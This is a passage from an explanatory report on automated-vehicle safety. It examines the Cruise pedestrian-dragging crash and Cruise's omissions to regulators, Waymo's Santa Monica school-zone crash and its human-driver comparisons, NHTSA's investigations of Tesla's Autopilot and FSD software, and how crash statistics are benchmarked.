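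| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet | |

The software's prediction in the first row was correct, because the pedestrian had left the lane before the car arrived. Koopman objects that the car more than doubled its speed while she was in the crosswalk ahead of it. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Whether the car violated that law is arguable, because she was crossing against the signal and the law leaves some room for judgement. But if the planner checked only whether the car's path and hers would meet, its designers had left out ordinary caution around pedestrians.

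The software also predicted the movements of the woman and the Nissan without accounting for a possible collision between them. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Exponent acknowledged that some human drivers would have braked or swerved. It also said the car's failure to predict that she might enter its lane was a contributing factor.

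### How the pull-over routine caused harm

A minimal risk condition is the safe stopped state that an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a traffic lane, so designers often prefer the side of the road. Cruise also had reason to keep lanes clear because its cars had repeatedly held up traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco.

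After a collision, Cruise's software either pulled the car over or kept it still, depending on who was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the aim was to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". In this crash, the software wrongly registered a collision with the side of the car, and the car pulled over. If the software had registered a person lying in front of the car, the car should have stayed still.

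According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent identified three errors behind this choice: the software didn't detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, but a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't identify what they were.

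These were perception failures, but the routine also depended too heavily on perception being right. If dragging a trapped person were 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes (an invented figure), pulling over would make sense only when the chance that someone was trapped was below one in 10,000. The chance could hardly be put that low two seconds after the car hit something, when it had just lost track of a pedestrian. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and investigated before driving on.

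Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote assistance before moving again. Remote workers connected to it within five seconds, while it was already pulling over, and one reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet. A rule to stay still until someone had checked would have worked even though the software had misread the collision. But the rule would sometimes have left cars blocking traffic after a harmless knock, the kind of disruption the pull-over routine was meant to prevent.

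The software never recognised that the woman was trapped. As her body resisted the car's movement, a front wheel began to spin. The car treated this as a fault in its ability to move and slowed to a stop. Without that response, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said the update would have kept the car where it was. Cruise didn't explain in the notice whether the update improved how the software classified collisions or set stricter conditions for moving after one. The recall also covered only what happens after a collision. It didn't address whether Cruise cars showed "appropriate caution" around pedestrians in the road, which was the subject of a broader investigation that NHTSA had opened in October 2023 and has since closed.

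### What Cruise failed to tell regulators

At 3:45 a.m. the day after the crash, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met officials that day. Cruise (2024) later filed a report on those meetings, written by Quinn Emanuel, with the California Public Utilities Commission. Staff planned to play a 45-second video showing the dragging and let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

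NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours of its meeting, but journalists saw only a clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. Cruise's executives had concentrated on showing that the Nissan was to blame. It was to blame for the first collision, but their account left out the second and everything that followed. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit.

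The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead anyone. They worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, also noted that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions (Smith, 2024).

The later penalties went further than the lawyers' findings. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that omitted the dragging. It also admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors. The Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500. The chief executive had already resigned, and the company had dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

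The omission also affects how much readers can trust other company accounts. Without the last seven seconds, this crash looks like a robotaxi braking for a woman whom another driver had thrown in front of it. Regulators would have had no reason, from that version, to examine the pull-over routine.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The car had dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left, and it was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. A school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl got up and walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital.

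The two federal agencies describe the scene differently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NTSB's later *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car, describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. It reports that the girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the SUV in front.

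Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. It cited a model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph. The NTSB confirmed the 17 mph but has not published an impact speed, so the 6 mph figure comes only from Waymo.

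### How the human comparison works

Waymo didn't name the model in its post. Koopman thinks the comparison resembles Waymo's established model, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. This imaginary driver is sober and is already looking towards the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that researchers fitted the model's response times to those of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. The basic relationship is a straight line:

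response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the signs of danger take to build, so the model responds quickly to a child who suddenly appears and more slowly to a car that gradually drifts out of its lane. Lowering *a* makes the modelled driver respond faster in every situation. This is roughly like choosing a better driver from the population, and it gives Waymo's software a harder test. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, adds that once the modelled driver responds, its braking increases at a constant rate up to a maximum. It can also steer away.

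A model like this measures how well a driver responds after a hazard appears. If the modeled driver starts at 17 mph in the same place as the Waymo car, the model can't show whether a careful person would have been driving at that speed.

Waymo's figures suggest that the car's speed before braking mattered a great deal. Under steady braking, a car's stopping distance is proportional to the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph therefore takes the same distance as stopping from about 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). If the car had been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching the girl.

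The next table applies similar arithmetic to the modelled human driver. It assumes that the human and the software both brake at 8 m/s² and that the human takes 0.75 seconds to start braking, though Waymo's post gives neither figure. Under these assumptions, the impact speeds in the post imply that the girl appeared about 6.9 metres ahead and that the software started braking after about half a second.

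| Approach speed | Modelled attentive human | Waymo's car |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at about 9 mph | Stops in time |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Changing the human's response time to half a second or a full second changes these results by at most about 2 mph. A driver with ordinary reflexes approaching at 13 mph would probably have done better than Waymo's car did at 17 mph. The girl was also running from the car's left, and the car hit her near its front right headlight, so she had nearly cleared its path. A slightly slower car might have missed her without stopping.

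### Whether the car showed appropriate caution

Koopman makes the same argument without the arithmetic in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, writing that a child appearing between vehicles near a school at drop-off time "is not an exotic, unexpected event". He thinks the car should be compared with a careful driver who slows down because of the risks in the scene, or avoids the street altogether. He told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, called on Waymo to release the video, which might show what the girl was doing before she ran out.

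In Waymo's favour, the car was already 8 mph below the limit. Many human drivers might have passed the queue at least as fast, so the company could be right that its car did better than most people would have. But the car had just turned from a stop sign and left a 15 mph zone, so it may have been speeding up. A log of its planned speed for the next few seconds would show whether it was keeping its speed down because of the school or accelerating to 25 mph.

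If Waymo's account is accurate, perception worked well once the girl was visible, so any failure came earlier. The software may have assigned too low a probability to someone emerging from the queue, which would be a prediction failure. Or it may have registered that risk but given it too little weight compared with making progress, which would be a specification failure. Mobileye's safe-driving rules require caution where visibility is limited, but engineers who adopt that requirement still have to decide how fast to assume a hidden child might run out.

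NHTSA opened investigation PE26001 on 28 January to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. Whether the car was cautious enough is a question about its objectives, which the 14 mph comparison doesn't answer.

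In June Waymo (2026) introduced a new reference model, ReD, that can represent a driver who anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict. It simulates how a driver's beliefs change as a scene develops and which manoeuvre the driver then chooses. ReD is much closer to what Koopman asked for, although Waymo's announcement doesn't apply it to Santa Monica. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the underlying research. Four of the seven authors worked for Waymo and the company paid for part of the university's research, according to the preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025). Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test how the modelled driver behaves near a school.

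Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had published a conclusion by early December 2026. NHTSA's investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

### Why one crash cannot give a rate

One well-documented crash can prove that a design is capable of a particular failure. The Tempe logs show that Uber's software could detect an imminent collision and still hold off braking, and no number of safe miles would change that. A crash can also show which change would have prevented it, as the San Francisco crash did with the rule about staying still.

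Earlier safe trips are weak evidence that such a flaw is absent. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. None of the incidents the NTSB describes would have shown how the software treated a person crossing outside a crosswalk.

It is much harder to establish how often a failure will recur. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles when the robotaxi dragged the woman. If such events happen at random, one event in that distance gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. Even that range overstates how precisely the rate is known, because people chose to study this stretch of driving after the woman was dragged.

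Cruise used simulations and past driving data to estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's was in late 2025, would have one every 5 to 50 weeks.

Calculating a rate also requires a count of miles or encounters, which companies don't always publish. According to IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute, no national rule requires them to report how far their automated cars drive. For the Santa Monica crash, the most useful figures would be how often Waymo's cars pass a school at drop-off time and how fast they are going.

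## Federal investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance software

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its engineers had programmed them to roll through some stop signs. The company has since replaced most of its hand-written driving code with the learned policy that Elluswamy describes. NHTSA had at least one investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software open throughout the change, so Tesla's record covers both kinds of software. In nearly every case a human driver was responsible for supervising the car, so the record also covers how well Tesla kept that driver attentive.

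### Rolling stops as written code

The rolling stop was a function of FSD Beta, a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could pass through a junction at up to 5.6 mph without first stopping if seven conditions held:

- The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
- The junction had stop signs on every approach.
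- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient as the car approached.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

This is an unusually clear specification failure, because the cars did what the engineers had written. The engineers had ranked the duty to stop below keeping moving when a junction seemed empty, as many human drivers do. The drivers who enabled the function presumably wanted this behavior, but the law requires a full stop.

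Two of the conditions for a rolling stop depend on what the software detects, and "no pedestrians detected" is also true when the software has missed one. A full stop protects against perception failures by giving the software and the driver more time to detect people. The rolling stop removed that protection whenever the software classified the junction as clear, even if it was wrong. At 5.6 mph, a car travels 2.5 metres per second. Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the function, which had been in use since October 2020.

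Because the behaviour was written in code, Tesla could describe it completely and remove it quickly. The company listed all seven conditions in the recall form's "cause" field, which Waymo has often left blank. Tesla met with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on the recall on 20 January, and planned to begin disabling the function through a software release in early February.

### Rolling stops learned from human drivers

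A network can learn from human drivers to roll through stop signs, just as it can learn to follow too closely. In a hypothetical set of 100 recorded approaches to an empty junction, the driver slowed to 4 mph and rolled through 95 times and stopped five times. A network that outputs the average would cross at 3.8 mph. One that outputs the most common action would cross at 4 mph every time, and one that reproduces the whole range of human behaviour would stop on one approach in 20.

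Developers can select recordings of full stops for training. At one full stop in 20 approaches, they would have to search about 200,000 approaches to find 10,000 examples, which is manageable for a company with millions of cars. Choosing the right examples is harder. People are more likely to stop fully when another car is coming, so a network trained on their stops could learn to stop for traffic instead of for the sign. The small policy that Sisask and colleagues trained in simulation behaved much like this, although it learned from rewards rather than from people. The most useful examples are full stops at empty junctions, which are also the rarest.

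Rewarding the network for full stops would avoid the search, but the engineers would again be specifying the rule themselves, in training instead of in the car's code.

A rolling stop that the network had learned would also be harder to recall, because Tesla would have no function to switch off and no list of conditions to copy into the recall form. It would have to retrain the network and then test at many intersections whether the car still made rolling stops.

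It can be difficult for outsiders to tell which system was driving. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the headline describes it only as "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot". The difference matters because Tesla intends FSD to drive on city streets but designed basic Autopilot's steering feature for motorways and similar roads. If FSD was on, it may have missed the sign or given it too little weight. Whichever system was on, the driver didn't stop the car.

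### Settings that let the driver choose

The first condition on Tesla's list let the driver influence whether the car obeyed a traffic law. A speed profile, which lets a driver ask for calmer or more hurried driving, can do the same less explicitly.

Suppose a rule-based planner is choosing a speed for one mile of road with a 30 mph limit. It adds 10 penalty points for driving at 35 mph and 40 points for driving at 40 mph. Three profiles differ only in the penalty for each second of travel.

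| Penalty per second | Total at 30 mph | Total at 35 mph | Total at 40 mph | Speed chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 48 | 51 | 76 | 30 mph |
| 1 point | 120 | 113 | 130 | 35 mph |
| 3 points | 360 | 319 | 310 | 40 mph |

The penalty for speeding is the same in all three profiles, but the car keeps to the limit in only one. If the engineers had made the limit a fixed rule, the car would drive at 30 mph whichever profile the driver selected.

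Developers could train a learned policy on examples of calmer and more hurried driving, with the chosen profile as an extra input. But people who drive above the limit may also follow too closely and roll through stop signs, so a driver who wanted only more speed might get a car that does those things too.

There is a good case for letting drivers choose how gently a car accelerates, since they and their passengers feel most of the effect. Speeding and rolling stops also endanger people outside the car, who have no say in the setting. The 2022 recall removed drivers' option to let the car make rolling stops.

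### Red lights and wrong-way driving

NHTSA has conducted several overlapping investigations of Tesla's software since 2021. Some cover FSD and others Autopilot, Tesla's older combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering.

| Subject | Vehicles | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Driver attention under Autopilot | 2.03 million | Opened August 2021; closed April 2024 after a recall |
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | 2.03 million | Recall query opened April 2024 |
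| Unexpected braking | 695,000 | Opened February 2022; closed June 2026 without a recall |
| FSD crashes in poor visibility | 3.2 million | Opened October 2024; upgraded to an engineering analysis March 2026 |
| FSD traffic violations | 2.88 million | Preliminary evaluation opened October 2025; data requested December 2025 |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | 1,000 | Petition under review since October 2026 |

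The traffic violations are the most relevant to objectives. NHTSA had 58 reports covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries when it opened the case, according to its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Other reports describe cars turning into oncoming lanes, crossing double yellow lines, or trying to enter a road past wrong-way signs. Others describe cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes marked for going straight.

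At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely at red lights and then driven on. They probably detected the lights, so simply missing them is a less likely explanation. But the software may have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, or the cars may have followed traffic moving off beside them. Some drivers also complained that the car's screen showed the wrong signal, which would suggest a perception failure. If a car correctly displayed a red light and drove through it, that would suggest a specification failure.

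Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem there. A fault that recurs in one place may come from an unusual arrangement of traffic lights or an error in the map. The agency doesn't describe what Tesla changed, and if the correction applied only to Joppa, it would not help at similar junctions elsewhere.

In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that could distinguish between these explanations, including a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the software classified each signal, sign and lane marking, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car was planning to do. NHTSA also asked about violations at railway crossings, which it had included in the investigation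 from the start. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, and that March Electrek listed the case as one of three concurrent federal investigations of FSD.

Because the driver remains responsible while FSD is on, NHTSA is focusing on whether sudden manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". If a car swings into the oncoming lane without warning, even an attentive driver may not have time to correct it. Tesla must assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

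### Poor visibility and needless braking

The visibility case is mainly about perception. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare. Tesla's software is designed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes investigators reviewed, it did neither until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

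People want drivers to slow down when they can't see. Engineers could write that as a rule or reward the behavior in training, but neither would have any effect if the software didn't detect that its view was poor.

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of reading the camera signal eliminated the problem with glare. NHTSA wrote that it did not know when the update had gone out or which cars had it. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

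On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Investigators will assess whether the system can "detect degradation and alert the driver with sufficient time to respond", according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports that the case now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. Electrek reported that the agency was looking at six more incidents.

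Unexpected braking is the opposite error, in which a car slows down for no reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records 354 complaints when the agency opened its investigation in February 2022. By the end of the investigation, NHTSA and Tesla had reports on about 25,900 cars, or 3.7% of those covered. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. This is a deceleration of between about 1.5 m/s², which is moderate braking, and about 9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road, which suggests that the software mistook shadows for obstacles.

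As with the flooded road, designers have to decide how likely a danger must be before the car brakes. A car with a 1% threshold will brake needlessly more often than one with a 10% threshold, but it will miss fewer real obstacles. Better perception can reduce both kinds of error.

Worse perception can increase both unexpected braking and failures to detect hazards. Tesla stopped using radar in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data on unexpected braking correlated with the change to cameras alone. The visibility investigation also concerns the limits of cameras. The change may therefore have contributed to both errors, although neither document establishes that radar would have prevented any particular incident.

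NHTSA closed the braking case on 29 June 2026 without a recall. It had identified no collisions, the cars had stayed in their lanes, and drivers had typically overridden the braking with the accelerator. Tesla had released two updates in early 2022, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. It did not report whether the updates made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles, which is the main risk in correcting this kind of error.

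Complaints are an uncertain measure of how often incidents occur. Braking complaints rose and fell with news coverage, including coverage of the investigation itself. Publicity may also have affected red-light complaints, which rose from 44 to 62 in the two months after that investigation opened.

### Speeding in school zones

The newest case is a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. Tesla, rather than a driver, is responsible for the speed of these cars. NHTSA received the petition on 23 September 2026 and counts four incidents. It has 120 days from receipt to grant or deny the petition, so a decision is due around 21 January 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Lambert adds that videos from the launch of the Austin service in June 2025 also showed cars exceeding the speed limit.

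Tesla did not immediately comment on the petition, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). The same outlet had reported in September on a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. If the robotaxis share that weakness, a perception failure could explain the speeding. School-zone limits are also harder to handle than ordinary ones because many apply only at certain times or while a light is flashing. But videos of cars speeding in several other places would fit a policy that has learned to drive a little over the limit, as people often do.

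### Supervision by an inattentive driver

When designers rely on a human to correct the software, their method of keeping that person attentive becomes part of the specification. In Tempe, Uber relied on an operator for emergency braking, and the operator was watching television. NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot covered the same weakness on a much larger scale.

The investigation began in 2021 with 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. Staff eventually reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. At least 13 of the remaining 467 were fatal, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). In 211 crashes, the largest group, the front of the car hit something in its path.

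Investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop, so five seconds is normally enough. In 82% of the incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

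Autopilot's failure to avoid the obstacle could have come from perception or planning, and NHTSA doesn't classify the crashes by which one failed. The fault in driver monitoring is clearer, because the agency found that drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". Tesla wanted attentive drivers, but its software checked for something easier to measure, so a driver could pass the check without watching the road. This specification failure in the monitoring could occur with either a rule-based planner or a learned one.

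Other features of the design discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. If a driver steered by hand to adjust the car's position, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering. Competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane-centring and resumed it afterwards. In 55 crashes studied in detail, the driver seemed to have unknowingly switched off the steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the crash came within five seconds.

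The agency concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with software that drivers were likely to trust a lot. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver isn't in control.

### The December 2023 recall and its remedy

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023. The company accepted in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances, but wrote that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. By calling the problem misuse, Tesla placed much of the responsibility on the driver. NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, which means designers should plan for it.

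The remedy had five parts. Tesla enlarged its warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and made the attention checks stricter near traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this option on, steering by hand switches off cruise control as well as automatic steering, so the car slows and the driver is more likely to notice the change.

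In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query after identifying 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives no injuries for them). The types of crash had hardly changed:

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the remedy installed |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
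| Driver switched off the steering unintentionally | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The similar percentages give no sign that the remedy was especially good at preventing unintentional overrides, which Tesla had designed the single-pull option to address. They also don't show that the remedy failed, since all three types of crash could have become rarer together. Twenty crashes are too few for a precise comparison.

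That option was off by default in cars already on the road. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) explains that drivers had to find it in a menu and could turn it off again even while driving. The agency's testers also covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the remedy. Tesla had meanwhile changed the sensitivity of one part of the remedy and released separate updates for crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. NHTSA asked why those weren't in the recall.

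Koopman told Transport Topics that Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy" to find out how little NHTSA would accept (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*). By January 2026, Tesla had installed the recall software in 2,007,492 cars, 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many drivers had enabled the single-pull option.

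### Why the record does not compare rules with learning

The coded rolling stop had no known collisions and the 2025 investigation includes 14 crashes, but the two groups are too different to show whether learned driving is more dangerous. The recall covered 53,822 cars in a test programme, and the function worked only at very low speed at quiet junctions. The later investigation covers about 54 times as many cars, on all kinds of road, and includes both FSD Beta and later supervised versions, so some of its incidents may involve older, hand-written code.

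Tesla also removed radar, introduced new computers and cameras, and expanded access to FSD from selected testers to people on free trials. A federal order has required companies to report crashes only since 2021, eight months after Tesla released the rolling-stop feature. Any of these changes could alter the number of reports even if the planner stayed the same. A fair comparison would run both planners in the same car on the same roads, which researchers can approximate in simulation.

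The evidence is stronger for a difference in what Tesla could explain. The company could list every condition for a rolling stop within days of discussing the behavior with NHTSA. For the red lights, investigators have had to ask for logs of what the software detected and planned in each incident.

### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla argues that its software prevents crashes overall. In response to the 2023 recall, the company said customers were "far safer" because they could choose when to use Autopilot, as EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* reported. Tesla reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, and one per 1.4 million miles without it. But Tesla designed Autopilot's steering mainly for controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so part of that gap would exist even if the software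 made no difference.

Tesla's executives have since made larger claims for FSD, including that it is "10x safer" than a human driver. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged these claims in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), based largely on a Reuters investigation. They object that Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed but compared them with national figures for tow-away crashes. If airbags deployed in 40 of every 100 tow-away crashes (an invented figure), this mismatch alone would make a system with no effect on safety look two and a half times as safe.

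The senators also note that Tesla compares its cars with an older national fleet that has fewer safety features. The company counts a crash against FSD only if the software was on within five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If FSD puts a car in danger and the driver takes control eight seconds before a crash, Tesla would not count that crash. Its count may also miss severe crashes that destroy the reporting equipment. Tesla redacts details of the crashes it reports to NHTSA.

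These objections cast doubt on the size of the safety benefit Tesla claims, but they don't show that supervised FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. The figures also measure the software and the driver together. When an attentive driver brakes for a red light that FSD was about to run, the miles before and after still count towards FSD's safety record.

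## What crash counts can and cannot show about a system's objectives

Waymo's crash figures are stronger evidence than Tesla's, because nobody was driving the cars and the company publishes how far they went. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance there. In the autumn of 2025, cars from the same fleet were driving past stopped school buses, but a crash count doesn't include such violations unless somebody gets hit.

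### Waymo's record against human drivers

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was inside its car. The gap between predicted and actual crashes is widest at junctions, where the benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles and Waymo's cars had 15. It is much narrower for rear-end crashes, with 169 predicted and 88 recorded. The benchmark predicts 93 pedestrian injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had seven.

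The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily injury claims. A follow-up covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. So newer vehicles alone don't explain Waymo's advantage.

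Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on these streets is an upper limit on how often injury crashes resulted from objectives its designers left out or ranked wrongly. The rate also includes crashes caused by other drivers and any caused by perception or prediction failures. It can't be divided among the kinds of failure, because an injury counts the same whether the software failed to detect a cyclist or gave too little weight to her safety.

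### How the human benchmark works

Comparing the fleet with human drivers requires crash and mileage figures for both, and the human figures take a lot of work to make comparable to the fleet's. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, so the comparison excludes the closed-lane incidents of 2026.

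It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the quiet half of a city and eight in the busy half, and split their driving equally, so their average is five. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving in the busy half, the fair benchmark is 6.8. A fleet with four crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 20% below the unadjusted benchmark and 41% below the adjusted one. The adjustment does not cover time of day, although human crash rates rise late at night.

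NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, while a robotaxi company must report all of its own. Waymo therefore also raises the human injury-crash rate to correct for under-reporting. If it divides by 0.68, the uncorrected rate from police records is about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than that. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

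A comparison between automated cars and human drivers also has to count the same kinds of crash for both. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo reported to NHTSA changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Few people would call the police about those, so the main comparison uses crashes with injuries and crashes with airbag deployments. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad as it is.

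### Objections and independent checks

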